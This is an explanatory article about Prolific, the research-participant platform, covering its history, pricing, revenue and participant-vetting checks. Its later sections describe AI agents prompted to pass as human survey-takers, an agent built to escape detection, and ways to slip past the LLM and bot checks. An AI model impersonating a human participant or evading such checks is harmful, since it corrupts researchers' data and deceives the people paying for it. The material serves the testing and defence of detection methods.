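# Prolific: the research-participant platform and its supply of human data for AI

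## What Prolific is and how it grew

Prolific is an online platform that recruits people for paid academic studies and for paid tasks that help train and test AI models. A psychologist might need 300 adults to fill in a questionnaire, or an AI developer might want to know which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Either can post the task on the site, offer a payment and choose what sort of person may see it. People who have joined the platform, whom Prolific calls participants, do the task on their own devices, often within a couple of hours. The customer pays each participant through the site and pays Prolific an additional fee.

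Prolific is based in London. It began in 2014 as a tool for university researchers, and its legal name is still Prolific Academic Ltd. AI developers became customers later, and at first they mostly bought what the company had already built for social scientists.

### Crowdwork before Prolific

Crowdwork is the practice of splitting a job into small tasks and offering them online to anyone willing, for a fee per task. Amazon opened the best-known crowdwork marketplace, Mechanical Turk, in 2005. Businesses post thousands of tasks there, such as labelling photographs, and workers pick the ones they want. Social scientists realised they could post questionnaires as tasks too and collect hundreds of answers overnight. Before, they had often had to bring students into a laboratory. The older alternative was a survey panel, a list of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires. A market-research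 firm keeps the list and sells researchers access to it. The firm recruits and pays the participants, so the researcher usually has little say in how they are recruited or what they are paid.

Prolific's two founders, Ekaterina Damer and Phelim Bradley, were both dissatisfied with the existing ways to recruit research participants. Damer said in Oxford University Innovation's *Oxford startup Prolific takes on Amazon* (2017) that Mechanical Turk's participant numbers were "highly inflated" and that the platform could do very little. Bradley said in Times Higher Education's *The Oxford student side hustle reshaping social science research* (2023) that doctoral students around him struggled to find enough suitable respondents, and found it tricky to question the same people again or follow how their opinions changed. He also wanted to get researchers away from "weird" samples, psychology's acronym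 for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who are heavily overrepresented in published experiments.

Asplund's later article for the investment-research firm Sacra, *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, presents Prolific as an answer to the bots and "professional Turkers" with automatic clicking software who had overrun Mechanical Turk. That may explain why researchers switched to Prolific in later years, but it fits the founding less well, since Damer complained in 2017 about numbers and features and said nothing about bots. Both founders were also selling an alternative to Mechanical Turk, so they had an interest in criticizing it.

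### From side project to company

When they founded Prolific, Bradley was at Oxford and Damer was a doctoral student at Sheffield, according to Oxford University Innovation's *Prolific plants $1.2m seed to take on Amazon’s online research market* (2019). Jemma White, the company's chief operating officer, simplified this in *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, telling Asplund that the founders were two Oxford PhD students building a tool for their own research.

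Accounts also differ on whose idea it was. In 2019, when Damer ran the company, its announcement traced the idea to her frustration at the lack of a good recruitment tool. In 2023, when Bradley ran it, he described noticing the trouble his social-science peers were having. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Damer wanted participants and Bradley, whose doctorate was in genomics, could write the software. He told Times Higher Education that it was a side project in his first year at Oxford, that the first platform took three months to build and that mostly colleagues used it.

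The founders incorporated Prolific Academic Ltd on 10 April 2014, according to Endole's *Prolific Academic Ltd*, a profile drawn from the UK company register, and launched the platform the same month. It went through the start-up incubator of Oxford University Innovation, the university's company for commercialising research. By March 2017 researchers had used it to collect more than a million responses in over 6,500 studies, or roughly 150 responses a study, about the size of an ordinary psychology experiment. At that time the company counted 1,300 researchers at more than 300 institutions as customers, and 70,000 registered participants.

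In summer 2019 Prolific joined Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley accelerator that coaches young companies for a few months in return for a stake. That December it announced a $1.2 million seed round, co-led by the investment firms Pioneer Fund and Altair Capital. Until then it had grown on its own revenue. Oxford University Innovation put the pool at "70,000-plus active participants". The 2017 figure was similar but counted all registered participants, and website registration lists usually include many people who never return, so the usable pool had probably grown a good deal.

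In 2019 the company planned to spend some of the money on an external API, which lets a customer's own software post studies and collect results without anyone using the website. White later told Asplund that the API's main users are the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models.

Damer was chief executive at the time of the seed round. Bradley, who had led product strategy as chief technology officer, took over as chief executive in 2021, according to his biography on Qwoted, a directory of experts for journalists (*Phelim Bradley, Ph.D*). Damer has since also left the board. By January 2025, Companies House, the official UK company register, listed seven officers, five of whom had resigned, leaving Bradley and Siddhartha Banerjee (*Company Overview for PROLIFIC ACADEMIC LTD. (08991598)*). White replaced Banerjee as a director that month.

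The company moved its registered office, its address for legal post, from Oxford to London in February 2022. The staff may have moved at a different time, but the company was issuing its announcements from London by 2023.

### The Series A and the turn to AI

On 12 July 2023 Prolific announced its Series A, a start-up's first large round of venture capital. It raised £25 million, about $32 million, from Partech, a technology investor, and Oxford Science Enterprises, which backs companies with roots in the University of Oxford. The press release, *Prolific announces £25m funding to improve AI systems* (Haycraft Mee, 2023), is the best record of the company's plans at the time. Prolific mainly wanted to sell to AI developers. It also wanted a stronger presence in the United States, where it already had more than half of its customers, including Google and Stanford University.

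In the pitch, Prolific named three problems with AI models that its participants could help with. Models make confident false statements, and participants could catch these through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they approve of. Models also pick up the biases of the people who label their data, and Prolific offered a more varied set of labellers. Finally, developers were facing trouble over text and images scraped from the web, whereas data made to order comes with a record of its origin.

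These arguments vary in strength. An ordinary participant can say which answer reads better but will often miss a false claim about medicine or tax law. The company seems to have recognised this, because it planned specialised groups within the pool, such as software developers who would comment on code written by AI. On bias, a varied pool is surely better than a narrow one, but a sample that matches the census on age and sex still consists entirely of people who join websites for paid studies. The copyright argument is sound, but it covers only the data people make on Prolific, which is a small addition to the other text developers use to train a language model.

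Prolific was already working for AI developers before 2023. White told Asplund that it had been a partner of frontier labs for over four years. She was speaking after Meta's 2025 investment in the data-labelling firm Scale AI, and no later than spring 2026, so the first such work must have come before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Revenue from AI clients grew fivefold in 2023, by the company's figures in TBTech's *Prolific marks pivotal year of growth*, and 17 "frontier AI model developers" were customers. The company used "frontier" loosely, since one of the three firms it named was Papercup, which made software for dubbing videos. Bradley gave Times Higher Education a similar example, in which participants had helped to tune a mental-health chatbot and make sure that it was safe.

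The larger labs' share has grown since. Asplund says revenue shifted in 2024 towards big contracts for training frontier models. Sacra estimates annualised revenue of about $350 million for April 2026, largely from that work. This figure includes the money passed on to participants. The staff grew from about 100 in 2023 to 145 in 2024.

There is no sign of a sale or another funding round since. Tech.eu's *Prolific*, an entry in a database of European start-up funding, listed nothing after July 2023 when checked in June 2026. That is weak evidence by itself, since the entry also omits the 2019 seed round. But Sacra's *Prolific*, a company profile, put total funding in August 2026 at $33.4 million, close to the sum of the two known rounds, and still listed Bradley as chief executive.

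### How big it is now

All figures for the platform's size come from Prolific itself, and no outside body audits them. On its website in January 2026, Prolific claimed more than 200,000 active participants in at least 38 countries, over 35,000 "data collectors" (the people who run studies) from more than 10,000 organisations, and more than 700 new studies a day. *Prolific in 2025* (Sinha, 2025), the company's review of its year, reported over 380,000 completed studies and tasks and more than 8 million hours of participants' time for 2025.

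The 8 million hours worked in a year are roughly the labour of 4,400 people in full-time jobs. Spread over 200,000 people, they come to 40 hours each, or about three quarters of an hour a week. The true average must be lower, because more people pass through the pool in a year than are active at any one moment. An average can't show whether a small group does most of the work, but it suggests that the typical participant earns only pocket money from Prolific.

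The size of the pool is harder to determine. Jones and Youens (2025), two Prolific employees, put it at more than 150,000 active participants in slides for Universities UK, the association of British universities. A month after the 200,000 figure, Prolific's *Get authentic data for your research in hours, not weeks*, a sales page for academics, listed "300k+". The pool may have grown quickly, and the company may also have been slow to update some of its pages. The count also depends heavily on the definition of "active", since a platform that counts everyone who did a study in the past year will report far more people than one that counts only the past month. The slides also say the company has researchers in 200 countries, which is more than the number of United Nations members. All these counts are best read as rough figures. The pool seems to have between 150,000 and 300,000 participants,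 compared with 120,000 at the time of the Series A.

Prolific also has a waiting list, which White put at over 1 million people at one point in her interview with Asplund and at 2 million at another. She said that people on the list have been through a first screening but still have to pass the full checks. The company also deliberately admits people only as demand for participants rises, so that those who log in find enough studies to do. The length of the list is therefore a better measure of how many people would like this work than of how many more the platform could employ.

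### Who the customers are

White divides the customers into four groups, starting with academics, who were also the company's first customers. Their studies range from behavioural experiments to research on AI. By late 2026 the company had a vice president for a division called Prolific for Research.

Frontier labs are the second group, and White calls them a key driver of growth. They use participants for safety evaluations, for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults), and to refine models after their main training. Most of these labs have their own annotators. White says they still come to Prolific because they sometimes want a second opinion on an in-house result or need a kind of person their own pool lacks.

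Another group of customers is smaller AI companies, which build products or specialised models and want people to test them. White said these customers need more help than the labs do and that their spending is growing rapidly. The remaining customers are businesses that do ordinary market research and mostly run their studies with little help from Prolific's staff.

She gave no breakdown of revenue between the four. One would help show which customers the company is likely to listen to, since 35,000 researchers can easily bring in less money than a handful of labs. She also insisted that Prolific "has always been a technology platform, not a labor marketplace", while Asplund, writing for the same firm that published her interview, calls it a "worker marketplace". She argues that, unlike a job board, Prolific's software does the matching and holds years of detailed information about each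 participant. That is a fair account of how Prolific differs from its competitors, but a less persuasive reason to drop the marketplace label, because customers on Prolific offer money for people's time and people decide whether to take it.

The market-research customers, along with some academics, now have a cheaper option in synthetic data, meaning answers that an AI model generates in place of people. White told Asplund that this could increase demand for human participants, since somebody has to check the output. But when Prolific surveyed 3,046 participants in 15 countries, 72% expected synthetic data to leave fewer studies for people like them, according to *Majority of Survey Participants View AI Replacements with Skepticism*, which the company published in November 2026. Both White and the participants have an interest in the answer, and the participants would lose income if there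 were fewer studies.

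## How a study runs and where the money goes

Suppose a researcher wants 500 adults to fill in a 20-minute questionnaire about sleep and will pay each of them £3. The researcher usually writes the questionnaire in separate survey software. Prolific finds the participants, sends them to the questionnaire's web address and handles the payments. A study for an AI developer follows the same steps, but the address might lead to a page where people chat with a model or compare its answers.

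### Setting up the study

The researcher fills in a form with the study's web address, the number of participants, the expected time and the reward each participant gets for approved work. The researcher also picks screeners, the filters that decide who may see the study. Prolific offers several hundred, including age, first language, religion, handedness and a participant's record on the site. Participants answer these questions in their profiles, usually before they know which study will use the answers, so they have less reason to lie than if an advert had asked for left-handers. If no filter fits, the researcher can put screening questions at the start of the study and pay a small fixed sum to people who don't qualify.

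Prolific divides the reward by the researcher's time estimate to display an hourly rate, according to *The study object*, its page for programmers. Here the rate is £9, the lowest Prolific recommends. Prolific also uses the estimate to set the maximum time a participant may take. A researcher who estimates 20 minutes for a study that takes 40 therefore makes the hourly rate look twice as high as it is, and may cut slower participants off before they finish.

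When the researcher publishes the study, Prolific checks that the account holds enough money and sets aside the full cost before it starts matching participants and sending out emails.

### Who gets a place

Prolific's software decides which eligible people get access to a study, and those people then take places first come, first served, according to Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?*. Popular studies can fill in the seconds between a participant seeing a place and clicking on it.

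Prolific doesn't publish its full formula for access to studies. Its *Submissions guide*, written for programmers, says the software considers how often people take part, their acceptance rate and "many more data points" to balance the chances of very active and less active participants. *How are studies distributed*, written for participants, mentions only that people who have done many studies recently may get fewer invitations. A few rejections could also reduce the work participants see, well before they put the account at risk.

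Prolific may also favour filling places quickly over balancing them between participants when a researcher applies so many filters that few people qualify. That can be a problem for psychologists, who often want people who haven't seen a standard experiment before. They can add a screener that caps the number of previous submissions, though this shrinks the eligible group further.

If a researcher sets no filters, the sample is whoever happens to take part. This became a serious problem when a TikTok video about the site went viral and samples became heavily female. In *We recently went viral on TikTok*, Prolific offered to credit its fees to researchers whose recent studies had less than 25% men, and said it would look into building a feature for balancing samples.

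### Quotas and representative samples

Researchers now have two ways to control the mix of participants. One is a quota sample, in which the researcher chooses the proportions, say 30% from Spain and 70% from France. The default is an even split between men and women. The quotas can define up to 75 groups, and the researcher can't change them after publishing the study, according to Prolific's *How do I balance my sample within demographics?*. If someone drops out, their place goes to another person from the same group.

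Prolific offers representative samples only for the UK and the US, matching each group's share of the sample to its share of the country's population. The standard version combines five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups into 50 subgroups. Other versions replace ethnicity with political affiliation or region.

Prolific requires at least 300 people for a sample matched to the census. It gives every subgroup one place, then shares out the rest in proportion to the census. The guaranteed places ensure that small groups appear, but they distort small samples. In a sample of 300 with 50 subgroups, 250 places remain after each subgroup gets one, so a subgroup with 10% of the population gets 26 places instead of the 30 that would match the census. A UK regional sample has 120 subgroups, so the guaranteed places take up 40% of a sample of 300. The distortion mostly disappears in samples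 of several thousand.

Rare subgroups can be slow to fill, and after 48 hours the researcher may loosen the rules. Prolific then drops the age requirement for the empty places and sometimes moves a place to a different sex or ethnic group. Prolific says most samples still end up at least 95% accurate, but its measure gives credit for partial matches. In its example of 1,000 people, 900 match their subgroup on all three traits, 80 match on two and 20 on one. This makes 2,880 matches out of a possible 3,000, or 96%, although one person in ten is outside the subgroup they were meant to fill. These errors are likely to cluster in the groups hardest to recruit.

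Even a perfect match covers only the traits on the list, and Prolific acknowledges that it doesn't yet balance its samples by education or social class. The oldest age bracket is 55 and over, so a sample could fill it with people in their late fifties and include nobody over 75, which would be a serious gap in a study of sleep.

### From the first click to payment

A participant who takes a place in a study follows a link to the questionnaire. Prolific adds their 24-character ID to the web address, and the survey software can record it with the answers. Prolific warns in *Data collection* that without the ID, the researcher cannot tell whose answers are whose or whose work to approve.

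At the end of a study, the survey software either sends the participant back to Prolific automatically or shows a completion code to paste in. The code confirms that the participant reached the end, and researchers can also use it to trigger an action. For example, they can create one code that approves the work immediately and another that holds it for review, then show each participant a code based on their answers. Participants who never receive a code can still submit their work.

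Each participant's attempt is called a submission, and Prolific gives it a status:

| Status | What has happened | What the participant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | The participant has taken a place but hasn't started | Nothing yet |
| Active | The participant is doing the study | Nothing yet |
| Awaiting review | The participant has finished and the customer has yet to decide | Nothing yet |
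| Approved | The customer accepts the work, or the review period runs out | The full reward |
| Partially approved | The study pays by time and the participant used only part of the maximum | A share of the maximum reward |
| Screened out | The participant doesn't meet the study's requirements | A smaller payment for the time spent |
| Returned | The participant withdraws, before or after finishing | Usually nothing |
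| Timed out | The participant goes over the maximum time | Usually nothing |
| Rejected | The customer refuses the work and gives a reason | Nothing, and a mark against their record |

A customer has 21 days to review a submission before Prolific approves it automatically. Prolific tells participants the limit is 22 days, to allow for time zones, and encourages customers to decide within a day or two. Approvals are final, but a customer can reverse a rejection. After approval, the money appears in the participant's account, and they can withdraw it through PayPal, according to Sacra's profile of the company.

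If something has gone wrong, the customer can ask the participant to return the submission instead of rejecting it. A return doesn't harm the participant's record, but they lose the reward. The customer can choose to pay for part of the work with a bonus.

If a participant answers every question but runs out of time before clicking the final button, the customer owes nothing, even though it has a complete set of answers in its own survey software. Prolific asks customers to approve such work wherever there is clear evidence of good faith, particularly if the customer underestimated how long the study would take. But Prolific depends heavily on customers to check, because it has no access to their survey software, as it tells participants in *Why does my submission show as timed-out?*

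### The platform fee

In Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, the company sets the platform fee at 42.857% of rewards for corporate customers and 33.3% for academics and non-profits. These odd percentages are three sevenths and one third, which work out at exactly 30% and 25% of the customer's total bill. The sleep study would cost:

| | Corporate | Academic or non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards (500 × £3) | £1,500.00 | £1,500.00 |
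| Platform fee | £642.86 | £500.00 |
| Total before VAT | £2,142.86 | £2,000.00 |
| Participants' share of the total | 70% | 75% |

VAT, the UK's sales tax, applies only to the fee. At the standard rate of 20%, it would add £128.57 to the corporate bill and £100 to the academic one. Prolific charges the same percentage fee on bonuses as on rewards, so it earns more when customers pay participants more. Customers pay nothing for returned or timed-out submissions unless they choose to.

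Asplund gives Prolific's fee as 33–43%, a range that runs from the academic rate to the corporate rate and doesn't reflect a rise over time. Another version of Prolific's pricing page, with a different set of plans, lists the same two rates. When representative samples went on general sale, they carried an additional fee, according to Cho (2019) in *Representative Samples Tool is Officially Live!*. Prolific no longer charges it. CloudResearch Connect, a rival platform, charges academics 25%, according to Sacra.

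These prices apply to customers who run their own studies. Labs that want Prolific's staff to run a project for them get a custom quote.

### Gross and net revenue

Estimates of Prolific's size are easy to misread because revenue can mean either everything customers pay or only the fee Prolific keeps. In the corporate version of the sleep study, the customer pays £2,142.86 (gross revenue), and Prolific keeps £642.86 (net revenue) to pay its staff and other costs. Both measures are legitimate, but gross revenue is more than three times net revenue.

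Sacra's estimate of about $350 million a year is gross. Sacra scaled up the pace of business in April 2026, about $29 million a month, to a full year, so a few large contracts could raise or lower the estimate substantially. Prolific would keep about $105 million of the $350 million if every customer paid the corporate fee, or about $88 million if every customer paid the academic fee.

The true figure could be outside that range, because much of the money no longer comes from work sold at list prices. Since 2024, according to Asplund, frontier labs have increasingly bought bundled contracts, in which one price covers selecting and paying participants, checking quality and running the project. Prolific might keep more than 30% of such a contract, since it does more of the work, but it would also spend more on staff. It might keep less if a big lab negotiates hard. Sacra's *Human Data Retention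 Enables AI Safety* quotes White as saying that net revenue and margins are what matter in the long term. That view is sensible, and Prolific could help by publishing those numbers.

Prolific's accounts at Companies House are older than Sacra's estimate for April 2026, but they are the firmest evidence available. According to Endole's summary, Prolific reported turnover of £19.38 million for 2024, up 38% on the year before. That is roughly $25 million at 2024 exchange rates, or one fourteenth of Sacra's estimate. The company had £5.77 million in the bank, and its assets exceeded its debts by only £84,000.

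A fourteenfold rise in under two years is unlikely. The summary doesn't specify whether turnover is gross or net, but net fits the other facts much better. If the £19.38 million were gross, Prolific would have kept at most about £5.8 million at its list prices. That is about £40,000 for each of its 145 employees to cover salaries, payroll taxes, servers and everything else, which is very little for a London software company. Prolific could have covered a loss with money from shareholders, and it issued shares that November, but its cash fell by only about £0.5 million over the year.

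The 8 million hours that Prolific reported for 2025 also suggest that its 2024 turnover was net. Even at $8 an hour, the minimum customers may offer, participants would have earned $64 million, and customers would have paid at least $85 million including fees. If the 2024 turnover were gross, gross revenue would have more than tripled in a year. If it was net, customers spent roughly $80–100 million in 2024, and Sacra's estimate implies that gross revenue grew about fourfold by April 2026. That is still very fast, but believable for a company that had started selling large contracts to AI labs.

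Prolific's 2025 accounts, due by the end of September 2026, are the next chance to check the estimate, but the bundled contracts may make them harder to interpret. Under UK accounting rules, a company that only arranges a deal between two others counts its commission as turnover, while a company that sells the service itself counts the whole price. Prolific looks like an intermediary when a psychologist posts a questionnaire, and more like a seller when it delivers a finished dataset to a lab. Its turnover could therefore jump partly because more of participants' pay counts towards it.

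## How Prolific checks that participants are real

Because the researcher running the sleep study never meets the 500 participants and Prolific never sees their answers, Prolific does most of its checking before and around the study. It calls the system Protocol and divides it into five layers: entry requirements, monitoring of the pool, tools that customers can run inside a study, performance records, and measures to keep good participants. The fifth layer includes minimum pay and a support team. These are not really checks, but the theory is that people who feel fairly treated answer with more care.

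Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, written for researchers who have to defend their methods to journals, distinguishes four threats: people who open accounts under false or duplicate identities, scripted bots that click through surveys more or less at random, AI agents that complete studies with no human answering, and AI assistance, where a real participant has a chatbot write some of the answers. An identity check works well against false accounts but does nothing to stop AI assistance, because the participant is who they claim to be.

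### Getting into the pool

Prolific invites 13% of the people on its waiting list, and 55% of those pass the entry checks, so about 7 in every 100 applicants get in. The 55% is the better guide to how strict the checks are, because Prolific invites people largely according to its demand for new participants. The wait probably also deters some fraudsters, who would have to queue again for every new account. Haycraft Mee (2026), in *Setting standards for authentic human data collection*, adds that newcomers are riskier because Prolific knows little about how they will behave, so it helps to let them in slowly.

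Invited applicants confirm their email address and phone number, show a government-issued identity document and record a live video selfie. Software from Entrust, an identity-verification company, looks for signs of a forged document or a deepfake and compares the face in the video with the one on the document. Prolific also uses internet addresses to find people with several accounts. According to Denison (2025), in *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research*, Prolific turns down applicants who use a VPN, a service that can hide where someone is. Banks (2025), in *Balancing transparency and security in authenticity detection*, wrote that existing participants won't be banned for using a VPN alone, since some people don't realise they have one.

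Denison gives a fraud rate below 0.1% and a false acceptance rate of 0.01% for Entrust's software. A false acceptance rate normally means the share of impostors a system lets through, but Prolific's *Pack* uses the same phrase for the 0.1% figure, so it isn't clear what either number measures. Prolific warns that the fraud rate applies only to the identity step. That step shows that a living person with a matching document was present at sign-up, but not who answers later studies.

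Applicants then take a trial survey, which Prolific uses to look for rushing, careless answers, failed attention checks and signs of AI use.

Prolific advertises the number of its checks, and that number has grown. An older Prolific page described Protocol as "40+ rules across 7 modules". In December 2025 Sinha counted over 50 checks with a 55% pass rate. In May, Bradley (2026) still gave over 50 in the open letter *The AI agent debate in online research*, but by October Haycraft Mee gave over 110, as does Prolific's *Participant vetting and identifiers*. The pass rate was still 55%. If Prolific had really doubled its checks, one would expect the pass rate to fall, unless the new checks mostly catch people who would have failed anyway. The company may also have changed what it counts. Denison used "over 50" for steps that people complete before admission, while the *Pack* uses it for automated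 checks that run at every stage. The count is a poor guide to quality in any case, since some checks stop far more cheats than others.

### Checks on people already in the pool

Prolific occasionally asks participants, without warning, for a new video selfie and compares it with their original document. Participants have one hour to respond. Prolific immediately suspends anyone who fails and sends anyone who misses the deadline back through all the entry checks, according to Denison.

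These repeat selfies are probably Prolific's best defence against people who sell or lend their accounts, because the new user's face won't match. They don't stop someone who runs an AI agent on their own laptop, who can look into the camera and then let the agent carry on. Denison's claim that an agent would lose access to an account when such a request arrives is therefore only true if the account's owner isn't around.

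Prolific also monitors behaviour on its site. If people refresh the list of studies constantly or click on places very rapidly, they may be using software to grab studies, so Prolific temporarily limits their access. Staff review hundreds of suspicious cases by hand each day, and the company audits a sample of the pool bi-monthly.

Prolific sees much less once a participant moves to the researcher's survey. It does know how long the study took, and it flags "exceptionally fast" submissions, which customers can choose to reject automatically. Denison's example of a suspicious time is three standard deviations below the study's mean. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times are spread, is often very large in online studies. If the sleep study averaged 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 7 minutes, the cut-off would be minus one minute and no submission could be flagged.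 The *Pack* describes a comparison with the median time instead, so the real rule is presumably more sensible.

Customers' approvals and rejections feed into each participant's quality score. People with too many rejections lose access to the platform, while those with the best records get priority for studies. This system only works if customers notice bad work, and they rarely seem to notice AI assistance. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 participants with their Prolific records. Customers approved 99.6% of the submissions made with ChatGPT's help, almost exactly the same share as for other submissions. In 60 of the ChatGPT-assisted cases, the instructions clearly banned AI and the customer had decided whether to approve the work, and all 60 participants got paid.

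Prolific's customers rejected only 0.5% of submissions in 2025. The company takes this as evidence that its earlier checks remove bad participants before they reach a study. That may be part of the explanation, but the rate would also be low if customers didn't look closely at submissions.

Denison also argues that building an AI agent to take studies isn't worth the effort. Prolific lets people do only one study at a time and may reject very fast work, so after weeks or months of development an agent would earn no more than an honest participant. But it would save its owner the time spent answering questions. The risk of getting caught is a better argument, because Prolific keeps many of its detection methods secret. A person testing an agent could lose the account at any point and would need a new identity to come back.

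### The two authenticity checks

Authenticity checks are software that customers can add to a survey at no extra cost. Prolific launched the LLM check in May 2025 and the bot check in February 2026. Both look for suspicious behaviour and ignore the wording of the answers. Prolific receives only the result.

| | LLM check | Bot check |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A participant who uses a chatbot for written answers | An AI agent or scripted bot that completes the study |
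| Behaviour it looks for | At least 15 signals, such as copy-pasting and switching browser tabs | More than 20 signals, such as mouse movements, pacing, clicks and signs of automated software |
| Questions it covers | Free-text questions only | All types |
| When Prolific advises against it | Very short answers, or tasks that need outside sources | Studies that require AI tools, accessibility tools, a virtual machine or a particular device |

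According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, both checks work with the survey tools Qualtrics and LimeSurvey, with Pavlovia, which hosts behavioural experiments, and with AI Task Builder, Prolific's own tool for labelling and evaluation tasks. They are on by default only in AI Task Builder. Prolific also listed the experiment builder Gorilla in late 2025 but no longer does. Customers who use other software or don't switch the checks on rely on the checks Prolific makes outside the study.

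The LLM check marks a submission "low" authenticity if all its free-text answers look suspicious and "mixed" if only some do, according to Prolific's *What is an authenticity check?*. Customers decide what to do, and Prolific advises them to read the answers before rejecting anyone. It also recommends telling participants not to use AI, which reduced AI use by 61% in its internal tests.

Multiple-choice questions are the largest gap. Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6% of AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, none of which the LLM check covers. A participant can ask ChatGPT to solve a reasoning puzzle and then click on the answer. The bot check covers that question, but it only looks for software doing the clicking. Participants could probably also get past the LLM check by asking ChatGPT on their phone and typing out the reply, since they would neither paste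 anything nor switch tabs. Some of the signals that Prolific keeps secret may catch them.

### What "98.7%" means

Prolific advertises the LLM check as 98.7% precise. Four measures are easy to confuse here:

- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really came from AI.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of AI answers that the check flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of human answers that the check wrongly flags.
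- Accuracy is the share of all answers, human and AI, that the check sorts correctly.

In the *Pack*, Prolific reports 98.7% precision, 78.9% recall, a 0.6% false-positive rate and 88.4% accuracy. The check therefore misses about one AI answer in five. Prolific's staff have confused precision with accuracy, which is about ten points lower. Banks wrote of "an accuracy rate of 98.7%", and a Prolific help page for participants who think the check has wrongly flagged them calls it "highly accurate (98.7%)".

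The four figures are also inconsistent if they come from one test. Recall and accuracy imply that slightly more than half of the test answers came from AI. If there were 1,000 answers, 525 from AI and 475 from people, a recall of 78.9% would mean the check caught 414 of the AI answers. For a precision of 98.7%, it must also have flagged five or six human answers, which is a little over 1% of the 475 and about twice the published false-positive rate. Perhaps Prolific divided the number of wrongly flagged answers by all 1,000 answers instead of by the human ones, which would give close to 0.6%. The *Pack* doesn't give the number of answers in the test, so readers can't tell whether it did.

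A larger problem is that the check's precision depends on how common AI answers are. Haycraft Mee tells customers in *Introducing authenticity checks* (2026) that the LLM check's flags are correct 98.7% of the time, but this holds only if AI writes about as many of their answers as in Prolific's test. AI writes far fewer in ordinary studies. Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance in about 1% of submissions. If 1% of free-text answers come from AI, 10,000 answers include 100 from AI, and the check catches 79 of them. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.6%, it also flags 59 of the 9,900 human answers, so only 57% of its flags would be correct. If the false-positive rate is really a little over 1%, most of its flags would be wrong.

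### How Prolific tested the bot check

The claim that the bot check is 100% accurate comes from an experiment that *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) described in February. Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and his team built an ordinary-looking psychology survey in Qualtrics and recruited 125 participants with the highest approval ratings on the platform. Five AI agents then took the survey 25 times each. Four were commercial products: OpenAI's GPT agent, Anthropic's Claude running in the code editor Cursor, Perplexity's agent and Google's Gemini. Prolific's engineers built the fifth to take surveys without being noticed. All five received the same prompt telling them to behave like a human.

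The team compared the bot check with six other methods:

| Method | Agents caught | Humans correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 100% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 93% |
| Visual illusions that confuse AI models | 100% | 71% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 85% |
| Ordinary attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Obscure questions that most people can't answer | 47% | 69% |

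A language model can easily follow an attention-check instruction like "select strongly agree." Mouse tracking did well because humans made about 85 movements a page, while most agents made 6 to 10. Gordon warns that the right threshold would differ between surveys.

The perfect score comes from a small test. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon said the test caught all 125 agent runs and flagged none of 124 humans, one person fewer than in his article. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Elsewhere Prolific gives the accuracy as "over 99.9%", but a single mistake in 249 cases would lower it to 99.6%.

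The choice of humans and agents also made the test easier. People with the highest approval ratings have done many studies without trouble, so they may be less likely to behave oddly than a newcomer or someone with an unusual computer. People whom researchers have watched take the survey would be a stronger baseline. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that its own AI tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of such people. Also, 25 runs of the same agent are much less informative than runs of 25 different agents, and the only agent designed to escape detection came from the company that built the check.

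In 2025, the Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could pass standard survey checks. He declined to work on a larger study that used Prolific's checker. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result, and that nobody could verify its claims because it hadn't made the checker available to outside researchers.

Even a very good check can produce a large share of wrong flags when agents are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submissions come from agents and a check catches all 10. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 990 human submissions, or about 10, then about half of the flagged submissions come from real people.

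The bot check seems to do much better than this. Haycraft Mee reported in October 2026 that the check had examined more than a million submissions and flagged 0.04% of them, or roughly 400. The figure doesn't show how many of these came from humans, but even if all of them did, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.04%, far below the limit that the original test could establish. This is the best evidence that the check treats ordinary participants fairly. It is weak evidence that the check catches agents, because a check that missed most of them would also flag few submissions.

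Gordon and other researchers have since used the check on samples from ten platforms. They report in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) that the flagged responses looked more like the work of old scripted bots than of language-model agents, so the original test with five agents is still the main evidence that the check catches modern agents.

Independent research supports Prolific's decision to check behaviour instead of text. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had language models answer three real surveys in several ways. Existing text detectors easily spotted simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. These agents still left behavioural traces, and combining the traces improved detection. But targeted prompting could hide individual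 traces, so Prolific will have to keep updating its check as people learn what it detects.

### The 100% Human Guarantee

Prolific launched its 100% Human Guarantee on 31 March 2026. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* offers customers "twice your money back for any AI agent our powerful study checks miss". Customers automatically receive the refund within 21 days, as credit for future Prolific studies. They get the credit whether they approve or reject the flagged submission.

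For a corporate customer paying £3 a person for the sleep study, each submission costs £4.54 including the platform fee and VAT, so the credit would be about £9. The formal terms are less clear. In its *100% Human Campaign Terms and Conditions*, Prolific promises twice the reward "plus the service fee and VAT", which could mean that it doubles only the reward and the credit would be £7.54.

The guarantee covers only studies published after 2pm UTC on the launch date with the bot check switched on. The help page lists Qualtrics, LimeSurvey, Pavlovia and AI Task Builder as eligible tools, while the terms mention only Qualtrics. The main exclusions are:

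- submissions that the bot check rates "mixed" or "high" authenticity, even if the customer has other reasons to suspect an agent
- evidence from the LLM check or from any other detection method
- submissions that participants return
- studies that require automated tools or assistive technology
- customers in Brazil, Italy and Spain.

Prolific can also change or cancel the offer at any time without notice.

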